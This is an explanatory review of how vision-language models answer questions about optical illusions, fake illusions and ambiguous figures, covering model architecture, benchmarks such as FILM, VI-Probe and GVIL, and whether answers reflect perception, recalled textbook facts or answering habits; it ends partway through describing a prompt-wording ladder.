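# How vision-language models respond to optical illusions, ambiguous figures and deceptive photographs

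## What illusions test, and how a vision-language model produces an answer

The Müller-Lyer figure, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised in 1889, has two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, as on an arrowhead. On the other they spread outward, and most people see that line as longer. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers show such models the Müller-Lyer figure, along with other illusions, ambiguous drawings, impossible objects and misleading photographs, and ask questions such as "Which line is longer?" They want to know whether the answers come from the picture, from remembered facts about famous pictures, or from expectations about the world.

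A model that correctly answers "They are equal" may have reached that answer in different ways. It may have extracted the two lengths from the image and compared them. It may have recognised the figure from textbooks and repeated the standard fact about it. Or it may lean towards "equal" whenever it is asked to compare two things. If one line is lengthened by a fifth, only a model that compares the lengths will change its answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for a habitual answer by asking each question in two opposite forms. If a model answers "no" to both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", its answers are not based on the lines.

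### Actual and apparent features

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of illusions in VLMs, uses Day's 1984 definition of an illusion as a "consistent and persistent" mismatch between how things physically are and how they appear in consciousness. Nobody can inspect a VLM's consciousness, if it has one, so experiments rely on two things that people can establish. The actual feature is what measuring the image would show, which in the Müller-Lyer illusion is that the two lines are the same length. The apparent feature is how the image looks to a typical human viewer, who sees one line as longer. The inducer is the part of the image that causes the wrong impression, in this case the fins, and the illusion answer is the one that reports the apparent feature.

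Whether the illusion answer is a mistake depends on the question. "Which line looks longer?" is about apparent length, "Which line is actually longer?" is about actual length, and "Which line is longer?" could mean either. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried both explicit wordings on the same images, and the answers changed a great deal. A wrong answer is not always evidence of an illusion. Zhang and colleagues credit a model with a human-like "different" only if it also calls the two objects the same when the inducer is removed. A model that fails this check may simply be bad at comparing things.

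### Kinds of test image

In illusions of size and geometry, the surroundings distort how we see a length, area, angle or alignment. Examples are the Müller-Lyer figure and the Ebbinghaus figure, in which a disc looks smaller among large discs than among small ones. In illusions of lightness and colour, the surroundings distort how we see a shade. Edward Adelson's checker shadow shows one square of a checkerboard in the light and another in the shadow of a cylinder. The two squares have identical pixels, but the lit one looks darker. These categories overlap, and *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts the checker shadow in a mixed class because it depends on depth and shadow as well as brightness.

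Illusory contours are edges that people see where none are drawn. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, people see a triangle between three discs whose notches face each other. Some still images appear to move. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, rings of repeating light and dark segments seem to turn as the viewer looks around the page.

A ruler is less useful for judging other test images. An ambiguous figure, such as the duck-rabbit, supports two or more incompatible readings. An impossible figure, such as the Penrose triangle, has parts that each make sense but cannot join into a solid object. Watanabe left both kinds out of a set of 25 classical illusions because they have no single correct answer. A deceptive photograph shows a real scene from a viewpoint, or in a light, that suggests something false, such as a distant person standing on a nearer person's palm. Measuring the photograph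 would not correct that error, because the false impression is about the scene in front of the camera.

### From pixels to words

Most VLMs share one basic design. The Qwen team (2025), in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describe a typical case from the Chinese company Alibaba, with three modules: a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers; a small connecting network, which converts those lists into a form that the language model can read; and the language model itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write such a system as a chain of functions. Slightly simplified, it is

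answer = LM( C(ψ(x)), φ(σ) )

where x is the image, ψ the vision encoder, C the connector, σ the question, φ the step that turns the question's words into numbers, and LM the language model. The encoder ψ takes only x. It therefore produces the same output for a picture whatever the user asks about it.

The software may first shrink the image, and then it cuts the image into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in Qwen3-VL. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra gives the example of a 2048 × 2048 image that shrinks to 1600 × 1600 at the "high" detail setting, to stay within a limit of 2,500 patches. Anthropic also sets size limits for Claude. Shrinking can erase a difference of a pixel or two between two lines before the model receives the image.

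The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates every list using the others. After many rounds, the numbers for a patch at the end of a Müller-Lyer line can also reflect the fins around it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, describes the result as a mixture of local detail and global structure. If something like a human illusion arises inside a VLM, this mixing of a part with its surroundings is a plausible source.

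The connector in Qwen3-VL then compresses each block of two by two patches into one visual token, the unit that the language model reads, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens this way. Google's Gemma 3 compresses more. It averages 4,096 patches into 256 tokens, or one for every 56 × 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). If one line in such an image is 300 pixels long and the other is 3% longer, they differ by 9 pixels, a fraction of one token's width. The tokens can still carry this difference, because each is a long list of numbers, but only if the encoder has learned to preserve it.

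Finally, the language model takes in the visual tokens and the question and writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Each choice depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written (*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). If the answer begins with "This is the classic Müller-Lyer illusion", then "the lines are equal" becomes a likely continuation, even if the lines in the picture differ in length.

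### Lost detail and learned expectations

*ResVision* (AllSpark team, 2026) measured how much detail survives from patches to finished tokens in the encoder of Qwen3.8, a newer model that also has 16-pixel patches and 32-pixel tokens. The team fitted linear decoders to rebuild small regions of an image from the numbers at each stage. Just after the patches had become numbers, the decoders could rebuild even very fine patterns. From the finished tokens, they recovered less than half of the variation in any pattern that repeated more often than about every 42 pixels. The team also compared fine stripes with the same stripes shifted so that light and dark changed places. The cosine distance between the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.42 after the first stage to 0.07 in the final tokens. A more elaborate decoder might recover more than a linear one, so these figures probably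 overstate the loss, but fine detail clearly becomes much harder to read.

The encoder can also preserve details that the language model fails to use in its answer. The same team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier recovered the correct number from the visual tokens every time, but the language model counted well when there were fewer shapes than tokens and never correctly when there were more. A wrong answer about a picture is therefore weak evidence that the encoder missed something.

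The evidence on the connector is more mixed. Li and colleagues checked whether images with similar encodings were still each other's nearest neighbours after passing through it. Roughly half of the neighbours changed in two open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet Qwen2.5-VL's rearranged encodings worked better than the originals in a search for matching pictures of birds, so rearrangement isn't necessarily harmful. In a second test, which bears more directly on wrong answers, they trained a network to rebuild each patch's encoding from the connector's output and looked at where it failed. When LLaVA misread a number in a photograph as 18, the network had poorly rebuilt the encodings of several patches that contained the answer.

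When the image doesn't settle the answer, a model can rely on a prior, which is what it expects before it uses the image. Priors come from the training data. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on captioned images, on web pages and books with their figures in place, and on a large collection of pictures of animals, landmarks, food and everyday objects, in which they deliberately gave prominent things more weight. This gives the model much more practice with the usual appearance of famous things than with exceptions. Watanabe points out that the training data also includes the famous illusion figures and their explanations. The Qwen team trained all three modules jointly for most of the process, so the encoder as well as the language model may have learned these expectations.

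Lost detail and a strong prior can lead to the same mistake. The AllSpark team's paper includes a counterfactual image, one altered to contradict common knowledge, of a sports shoe with four white stripes instead of the familiar brand's three. At the original size, where the stripes covered two tokens, the model counted three. When the team enlarged the whole photograph so that the stripes covered eight tokens, it counted four. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, so the original already contained the fourth stripe. The model may have fallen back on the usual number when the stripes were hard to resolve, or four blurred stripes may simply look like three, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

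### Why knowing the truth does not remove an illusion

Illusions interest psychologists because they expose assumptions that normally help people see accurately. In the Ponzo figure, two equal bars lie across a pair of lines that converge like railway tracks. A common explanation is that the visual system treats the convergence as a sign of distance. A more distant object has to be larger to fill the same stretch of the image, so the upper bar looks longer. In a photograph of a real railway, that inference would be right. In the checker shadow illusion, the visual system similarly allows for the shadow, which people need it to do when judging the colour of a real surface.

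Illusions also persist when the viewer knows the truth. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal, and the Ames room, a distorted room in which one person looks far bigger than another, fools even somebody who built it. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argued that such cases show a clear separation between what people see and what they believe. He concluded that "early vision", the part of the process that works out shapes and surfaces, is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals do not change its output in a way that makes sense given what the person believes. Knowledge can act before early vision, by directing attention, and after it, when the viewer decides what the object is.

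Pylyshyn was arguing against a tradition, led since the 1940s by the psychologist Jerome Bruner, that treats perception as a kind of problem-solving influenced throughout by needs and expectations. Some researchers still disagree with Pylyshyn and hold that expectations reach every level of perception. Both sides accept that the Müller-Lyer lines keep looking unequal even to people who know they are equal, but they disagree about where knowledge enters the process.

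The encoder in a VLM of the kind described above is impenetrable by construction. It never receives the question, so a user who states the true lengths cannot alter its output. Anything in the prompt can influence the language model, however. If the user states that the lines are equal, asks which one looks longer, and still gets the illusion answer, there are two possible explanations. The encoder may represent the lines as different, regardless of what the user says. Or the language model may have learned that people describe the line with outward fins as longer, and answer accordingly. Watanabe ran this test on two Claude models, found that many illusion answers persisted, and concluded that these explanations could not be distinguished from the data.

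### What the evidence has to separate

A model that measured accurately would get the actual feature right in every version of a figure. If a model gets some versions wrong, and the opposite-question test has ruled out an answering habit, three possible explanations remain.

The model may be responding to the picture as a person would, with the fins affecting how it encodes the lines. If so, its answer should switch to the other line in a reversed illusion, where the lengths are still equal but the fins make the other line look longer. It should also stop giving the illusion answer for a control image, which shows the same lines without fins.

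The model may instead be recognizing the figure and recalling the standard answer. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, that answer is "equal" when the question is about the lines' actual lengths and "the one with outward fins" when the question is which line looks longer. People would also give the second answer, so agreement with people is poor evidence of human-like vision. A better test is a fake illusion, which resembles the famous figure but is just as it looks, such as Müller-Lyer lines that really differ in length. Asked about the actual lengths, a model relying on recall would wrongly answer "equal" there too. A model may also use different methods for different figures, which is one reason to test many of them.

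The answer may instead reflect uncertainty. The visual tokens may not contain enough information to tell which line is longer, or the question may not make clear whether it is about the actual or the apparent feature. An uncertain model should sometimes change its answer when the question is repeated, report low confidence, and report more confidence as the real difference between the lines increases. Its wording alone is a poor guide to its uncertainty, because a language model can write a firm sentence on weak evidence and a hedged one on strong evidence. Researchers have to compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

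## Answers recalled from the famous figure

Fake illusions are the most direct test for recall. If the Müller-Lyer lines are drawn with different lengths, a model that repeats the textbook fact will still answer "equal".

An unchanged answer doesn't prove recall, because the model may be bad at comparing lengths, it may call any two things equal, or the fins may interfere with the comparison. The main difficulty in these experiments is ruling out these other explanations, and the early experiments only partly did so.

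### Fake versions of ten illusions

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten well-known figures and made a fake version of each. His Müller-Lyer arrows had shafts of very different lengths, and his Ebbinghaus circles actually differed in size. One classic grid makes people see grey blobs at its crossings, so he drew one with real blobs. He replaced the duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck, and an elephant whose legs nobody can count with an ordinary elephant. For every figure except the elephant, he also made a control, a simpler picture to check that a model could answer the question at all. A model might call the lines in a fake equal, for example, only because it calls any two lines equal.

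Ullman showed the pictures to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision, with a short question such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" A reply scored 1 if it was human-like and 0 otherwise. A reply to a genuine illusion counted as human-like if it gave the answer the illusion suggests or described the illusion, while a reply to a fake or a control had to report what was plainly there. People should score 1 on every picture, but he took this as obvious and didn't test any.

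The three leading models did well on the genuine illusions but treated most of the fakes as illusions too. The other five did poorly on every type of image, roughly as a model would if it gave the same reply to every picture. When Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated all or nearly all of the fakes as illusions, and did much worse on the controls as well. This shows that a few added words can bring out the standard answer, but it is weaker evidence against the models than the first result, because the added words are false for a fake, and a person who heard them from an experimenter might also start looking for a trick.

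Even without the added words, the three leading models sometimes described the plain control pictures as illusions, for instance when asked whether some horizontal lines were crooked or straight. The controls therefore couldn't serve the purpose Ullman had planned for them. Still, a simple habit of answering "same" would not produce these replies. A model that calls a plain picture an optical illusion is drawing on something it has learned about illusions. The question, rather than the picture, may have triggered these replies, since people seldom ask whether lines are crooked or straight except about figures like the café wall, where straight lines look tilted.

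### Separate questions about what is and what appears

Ullman judged free-text replies himself, and his questions left open whether they were about actual or apparent features. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called FILM that avoids both problems. For each image, the model answers two multiple-choice questions: which red circle is bigger, and which appears bigger. The instructions explain the difference. The left circle appears bigger in both the genuine Ebbinghaus figure and the fake. The two circles are actually the same size in the genuine figure, but the left one is bigger in the fake, so only the answer about actual size should change.

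The researchers tested their drawings on 52 people. They dropped their Ponzo figure because only 28.9% of them saw any difference between its two bars. That left 112 images covering 14 illusions: 28 genuine, 28 fake and 56 controls without inducers.

On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time and Claude 3.5 61% of the time. The most common human answers were right on both questions for 62.5% of the images, so the models looked at least as good as people. (Two LLaVA-NeXT models scored 7% or less and were left out of the rest of the analysis.) Shinozaki and colleagues then checked each model's answers to the fake versions of the figures it had got fully right. GPT-4o got both answers right on 3 of 21 fakes, and Claude 3.5 on none of 17. The most common human answers were right on every fake. In almost all their errors, the models answered that one circle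 appeared bigger and that the two were actually the same size, which is correct for the genuine figure. Giving the models a worked example, or asking them to examine their own reasoning, helped very little.

The surrounding circles affected GPT-4o's answers. It made this error on 17 of the 21 fakes but on only 8 of the matching controls, which left the circles out. Claude 3.5 made it on 16 of 17 fakes and 15 of 17 controls, so the famous figure seems to have had hardly any influence on its answers. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call things the same.

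Recall can't be the whole explanation. On those 17 controls, Claude 3.5 was right every time about which item appeared bigger. The controls had no inducers to remind it of a famous figure, so it must have got this from the picture. In 15 cases, it then said that the items were actually the same size. A model that couldn't tell the sizes apart would not do this, and neither would a model that answered "same" to everything. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because the phrase "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" implies that the actual feature differs from the apparent one. But people read the same words and were not misled. Perhaps Claude 3.5 had learned the general lesson that things in pictures like these are not as they look, and applied it without needing to recognise any particular figure.

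### Graded changes and matched controls

FILM's main comparison uses about 20 images per model. VI-Probe, which Sun and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, is far larger. It covers 27 illusions: 11 of size and length, 7 of brightness and colour, and 9 of orientation, such as straight lines that look bent. The published dataset, *VI Probe*, has 290 original illusion images, which vary in features that should not affect the answer. Each original has ten altered versions in which the things being compared really do differ, by graded amounts. Every original and altered image has a control without the inducers. Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family.

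The models answered every question in both its "same" and its "different" form. Four measures describe the pairs of answers:

- Polarity-Flip Consistency (PFC) is the share of pairs in which one answer is "yes" and the other "no".
- Polarity-Flip Accuracy (PFA) is the share in which both answers are right.
- The Template Fixation Index (TFI) is the share in which the model gives the same answer twice. It equals 1 − PFC.
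- Coherent but Wrong (CbW) is PFC − PFA.

The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one of the two questions in each pair. A model that gives opposite answers is therefore either right on both or wrong on both, and CbW counts the pairs where it is wrong on both. Random guessing would give a PFC of 50% and a PFA of 25%. GPT-5 gave consistent answers on 92.3% of pairs (PFC) and correct answers on 61.2% (PFA), so it was consistent but wrong on the other 31.1% (CbW). Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of pairs. Its consistency is barely better than chance, so its other results mean little.

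In the rest of the analysis, an image counts as correct only if both answers are right. The table shows the results for seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, no inducers | Altered, no inducers | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.21 | 47.41 | 55.86 | 66.14 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
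| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 was right about more than nine in ten of the original illusions and fewer than one in twenty of the altered ones. Some of that drop might have nothing to do with illusions, because a model could find real differences hard to spot in any picture. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the drop on illusions by the drop on controls, and call the result the illusion multiplier:

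R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered images| / |the same difference for the controls|

(They add 0.001 to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) For GPT-5 this gives

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

so its accuracy fell about twice as far with the inducers as without them. For Claude Opus 4.1 the two drops are almost equal, 40.38 and 39.80 points, and R is 1.01. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they are 5.14 and 22.24 points, which gives 0.23, though Haiku's first "drop" is really a rise.

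Sun and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as memory overriding the picture, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and an R below 1, in most cases, as a sign of weak visual processing. They make an exception for Haiku 4.5, which did well on the controls, and conclude that it relies on the picture. They also note that the flagship models depend most on memory. GPT-5 has a higher R than its smaller versions, and Opus 4.1 has a higher R than Haiku 4.5.

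### A habit of answering "same"

A score like GPT-5's has a simpler explanation. In 25 of the 27 illusions, the original shows two things that really are the same, or lines that really are straight, parallel or aligned. In the altered images they aren't. A model that always answered "same", without recognising anything, would score 100% on those originals and 0% on their altered versions.

Asking opposite questions can reveal a model that always answers "yes", but not one that always means "same". That model would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so it would look consistent. It would also average 50% across original and altered images. Most of the 15 models average between 46% and 49%. Sun and colleagues warn that such averages look like guessing and hide large drops, but a fixed answer would also produce roughly the same averages.

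The controls are a better test, because a fixed preference for "same" should cause as many errors without the inducers as with them. GPT-5 failed on 96% of the altered illusions but 48% of the same comparisons without inducers, and a constant preference cannot produce that gap. But GPT-5 still failed on many altered controls while getting nearly all the equal ones right, so about half of its failures on altered illusions would occur even without the famous figure. Opus 4.1 failed on 72% with inducers and 51% without. Qwen3-VL-32B failed on 84% and 76%, so recall can explain little of its failure rate.

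The controls show that a fixed habit of answering "same" cannot fully explain GPT-5's results, though something like it explains much of the results for nearly every model. They don't rule out a habit that grows stronger as the comparison gets harder. The fins and surrounding circles may remind a model of the famous figure, but they also clutter the image. If clutter makes a model less certain, and it answers "same" when uncertain, its accuracy would fall further with these inducers even if the illusion were absent from its training data. Ruling this out would require a control with unfamiliar clutter, such as random strokes as long as the fins, but VI-Probe's controls remove the inducers without replacing them.

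### When bigger changes look harder

The controls have another oddity that needs explaining before we can rely on them much. Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy against the strength of the change. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% at every strength, which they take as a sign of complete memory override. On the matching controls, its accuracy fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength rose. It should have risen instead, because a large difference between two plain lines should be easier to see than a small one.

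The supplement to the paper by Sun and colleagues doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, but the dataset suggests a partial explanation. In *VI Probe*, the Müller-Lyer strengths run from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, and the correct answer to the question about equal length is always "no". The gap at 1.0 suggests that strength is the ratio of the two lengths, with 1.0 meaning equal. If so, the lengths differ less at 0.9 than at 0.5, and accuracy should fall between those strengths. But accuracy should also recover from 1.1 to 1.5, as the difference grows again, and the paper reports no such recovery.

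The written account of the curves also gives the gap between GPT-5's two curves as a constant 62 points or so, which is impossible if one curve stays near zero while the other falls from 70 to 25. The reported changes in accuracy with strength shouldn't be relied on much until somebody recalculates the curves from the published images. The averages in the table don't have this problem, since they don't depend on the order of the strengths.

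### The case for recall in single figures

The supplement gives separate results for two illusions, and those for Müller-Lyer are much stronger evidence of recall than the overall averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a real difference in length 94% of the time when the lines had no fins, but 1% of the time when they did. Opus 4.1 fell from 88% to 3%, and GPT-5 from 55% to 1%. All three models were right about every genuine Müller-Lyer figure.

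A general habit of answering "same" can't explain Sonnet 4.5's results, because the model hardly ever gave that answer wrongly when the fins were missing. Visual clutter from the fins is also a poor explanation. If the strengths are ratios, some lines in the altered set differ by half their length, and a few short fins would have to make even those impossible to compare.

A human-like illusion doesn't explain these scores either. The ratios fall on both sides of 1, so the line that the fins make look longer really is longer in half of the altered figures. Anyone fooled by the fins would find those especially easy to call different. In the other half, the fins offset the real difference, and a person might sometimes see the lines as equal. A model fooled in this way would score at least 50% overall, but these three scored between 1 and 3%. Recall of the textbook answer best explains these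 models' results on this figure.

This pattern doesn't extend to every model. Qwen3-VL-235B was right about 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer figures but only 32% of the same lines without fins, so the fins helped it. Sun and colleagues suggest that it was using the geometry of the figure. It didn't handle the Ebbinghaus figure the same way, getting none of the altered versions right but 45% of them when the surrounding circles were removed.

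Sun and colleagues tested for recall more directly by showing only the inducers, either fins with no lines between them or rings of circles with nothing in the middle. They then asked the usual question about the missing lines or circles. For both figures, GPT-5 always answered as if the missing shapes were there and equal. This looks like recall without visual evidence, and they describe it as a pure hallucination. It would be an odd answer if the models could respond freely, but they had to finish with a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no" and had no option for a question that made no sense. The Müller-Lyer fins also still mark out two equal distances. GPT-5-Nano always answered "equal" too, although it scored only 45% on the genuine figures and so can hardly have had a firm memory of the answer.

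### What the ratio R hides

R takes the absolute value of each drop, so it doesn't show whether a model did worse or better on the altered images. For example, GPT-4o-mini, one of four older models in the supplement, got 19.83% of the original size illusions right and 66.94% of the altered ones. Its R is 1.15, which by the usual reading means that memory overrides the picture, but a model recalling "equal" would do better on the originals than on the altered images. Sun and colleagues recognize the problem in this case and attribute the result to weak memories of the illusions, which they say let the model use visual analysis.

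Visual analysis should also have helped GPT-4o-mini with the original illusions, but the model did badly on them. It was right about 94% of the equal pairs when the inducers were absent and only 20% when they were present. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar drop on illusions of size, from 91% to 26%. These drops would occur if the inducers distorted the comparison, as they do for people, but also if they added clutter that pushed an unsure model towards answering "different".

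GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 are also more alike than they first appear. GPT-5 has the highest R of the 15 models and Haiku one of the lowest, but each model's average accuracy across original and altered illusions is 48.09%. Without inducers, their accuracy is 74.40% and 72.67%, so the inducers lowered both by about the same amount. GPT-5's errors are nearly all on the altered figures, while Haiku's are spread over both kinds. Haiku may be a little better than its average, because it contradicted itself on 31% of pairs, against 17% for GPT-5, and every contradiction counts as an error. Even so, these results are weak evidence that one model reads the picture and the other ignores it. Both could equally be losing track of the comparison and leaning towards different answers when they do.

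Averaging over all 27 illusions also hides differences between them. Opus 4.1 has an overall R of 1.01, which Sun and colleagues interpret as memory and perception competing. For the Müller-Lyer figure alone, its R works out to (1.00 − 0.03) / (1.00 − 0.88), or about 8, and Sonnet 4.5's to about 16. GPT-5's is only 2.2, because it was worse at comparing the plain lines. Across Anthropic's models, removing the inducers from altered images raised accuracy by 25.8 points for illusions of length and by 2.1 points for illusions of colour. An R near 1 may therefore result from pooling figures where the model recalls the answer with figures where it doesn't, rather than from memory and perception competing within each answer.

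The claim that larger models rely more on memory is less well supported, for the same reasons. Larger models have a higher R in each of the three commercial families in the main test, but the order is reversed among the older models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 1.45 and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.28. Yet Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87% on original size illusions to 12% on altered ones, while Haiku's fell only from 60% to 35%, which suggests that Sonnet relies more on memory. The four accuracies are a better guide than the ratio to which model depends more on the textbook answer.

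### Newer models

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. The closest thing to a rerun comes from the DataCV Challenge (2026), which asked teams to improve models' answers about illusions without further training. One of its two tasks used images from VI-Probe. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, entered with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a related model. They first ran the validation images without tools and found that accuracy was near-perfect on the originals and well below chance on the altered ones. They give no exact figures. They also ran no controls without inducers, so a bias towards answering "same" could explain the result as well as recall could.

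The tests that gave the model drawing tools are more telling. For a figure in which lines may or may not be straight, the model drew a straight reference line in the right place and then looked at an enlarged crop. The crop showed the figure's line curving away from the reference, but the model often still reported that the figure's line was straight.

Wang and Wang attribute the models' errors to training data. Nearly all the illusion images on the web are genuine, so a model has no chance to learn that an image can look like a Hering or Ebbinghaus figure without being one. They think it unlikely that the models have inherited human illusions, because people can be fooled in either direction, depending on the drawing, while the models they tested erred in only one. The training-data explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on many fakes and then showing it illusions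 it had not seen faked. It also would not explain the results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which often failed on the genuine figures.

Other entries to the contest show that newer models can do far better with help. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, report 90.48% on the 630 test images with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the images to weaken the inducers, wrote a special prompt for each type of illusion, and took a majority vote over five answers. The score is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would answer if given the unedited image and an ordinary prompt.

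The contest results are confusing. *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026) gives a ranking for the same task in which the best team scored 71.67%, and both papers claim second place. Six of the nine teams in that ranking did better on original images than on altered ones, one by 83% to 35%, so even systems built to avoid the problem tended to show it to some degree.

Recent models can still recognise famous illusions. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could name several figures. Claude and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures correctly in all 20 attempts at each. Gemini did the same for two of them and named the third correctly in 13 of 20 attempts. None of the models named the little-known Watanabe illusion. A model has to recognise a figure before it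 can recall the standard fact about it, but recognising the figure doesn't mean that its name decides the answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *IllusionBench* that leading models have already learned the classical illusions, so those figures are a poor measure of what the models can see. Unfamiliar figures avoid this problem because the model has no textbook answer to repeat. If a model gives the illusion answer to a figure it has never seen, or changes its answer when the parts that cause the illusion change, its answer must depend at least partly on the picture.

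## Answers that follow the picture

A network trained only on images can't repeat a textbook answer about an illusion. If it responds to the illusion as people do, the response has to come from the picture and from what the network learned about ordinary scenes.

### Networks without language

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested the rotating snakes illusion on PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. They trained it on about five hours of film from cameras that visitors to Disney World had worn on their caps. Then they fed it 20 identical frames of the illusion and had it predict the next ones. The predicted frames rotated slightly, in the direction that people see. A control picture with the same shapes and colours, which looks still to people, produced almost no rotation.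 The effect took about 400,000 frames of training to appear, ten times as many as PredNet needed to predict the turning of a real propeller.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported in 2019 that illusions of colour and brightness could also deceive convolutional networks, an older type of image network. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists similar brightness shifts in more recent image generators. Yang and colleagues suggest that brains and networks are both under pressure to get the most information out of limited input, and so may develop the same shortcuts, such as exaggerating the contrast at an edge.

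The resemblance has limits. After watching stripes drift to the right for half a minute, a person sees a still object slightly too far to the left. This motion aftereffect depends on what the person saw just before, since the picture of the object stays the same. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, measured it by asking 22 people to click where the centre of a briefly flashed object had been. The clicks shifted by 0.33 degrees of visual angle between rightward and leftward stripes. The team also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The positions they decoded from its neurons shifted in the same direction, by 0.84 degrees, although only the shift after rightward stripes was statistically significant on its own.

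Five of the seven artificial networks in the York study process each image separately, so the stripes could not affect them until the team built in a fatigue effect copied from neurons. Even then, the shift stayed below 0.002 degrees. The other two networks carry information from one frame to the next, so they are the fairer test. One showed no shift, and the other moved 0.019 degrees in the human direction, about a seventeenth of the human effect. *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reported in October that the work had appeared in *Current Biology*. The team tested no VLMs, but by the same reasoning, a VLM encoder that processes each picture separately can't produce an aftereffect.

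### Early tests with language

Zhang and colleagues added language to these tests in 2023 with a benchmark called GVIL (Grounding Visual Illusion in Language). They tested twelve models from four families on its 100 images. In three of the four tasks, the model had to use a description that is true only of how things look, such as "the smaller orange ball" for one of two balls of equal size. Every image had a flipped partner in which the human answer changed sides. A model's responses to a pair counted as human-like only if they agreed with people's on both images.

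A model that always chose the left ball would score 0% on this measure, and one that guessed between two options would score 25%. No model scored above 14.0% on the two question-answering tasks, so most of them were probably naming the same side twice. They did better when asked to draw a box around the object, and the best model reached 44.5%.

Larger models gave more human-like answers. Zhang and colleagues found strong correlations with model size in six of eight comparisons, but each comparison used four models, and only three of the eight correlations were significant at the 5% level. They also examined the OFA models' internal processing, which gives more direct evidence that the inducers affected the models. As these models processed "the smaller orange ball", they gave more weight to the ball that people see as smaller, and the larger OFA models did so more strongly. When the researchers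 removed the inducers, the models weighted the two balls almost equally. The inducers had less effect than a real difference in size.

### The instruction ladder

The models tested in GVIL were poor at comparing things even without an illusion, and some of its images came from well-known sources. Watanabe's study of November 2026 avoids both problems. Watanabe, who also led the PredNet work, wrote a program that drew new images of 25 classical illusions in varied colours, sizes and positions. It drew four images each of the normal illusion, a reversed illusion and a control without the inducers, for a total of 300.

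Thirteen of the illusions are two-sided, with a question about which of two things is longer, lighter and so on. Reversing the inducers makes the other one look longer or lighter. The other twelve have a yes-or-no question, such as whether two lines look parallel. Their "reversed" version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. For example, straight lines seem to bow outwards in the Hering figure and inwards in its reversed form.

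Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways, which form the rungs of the ladder.

| Rung | Wording for the Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact (the line that looks shorter is really slightly longer), then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
| 0 | "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | The rung 0 question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
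| 3 | The rung 0 question plus the information that this is an illusion |
| 4 | The rung 0 question plus the kind of illusion, here one of length |
| 5 | The rung 0 question plus the illusion's name |
| 6 | The truth (the lines are the same length), then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |

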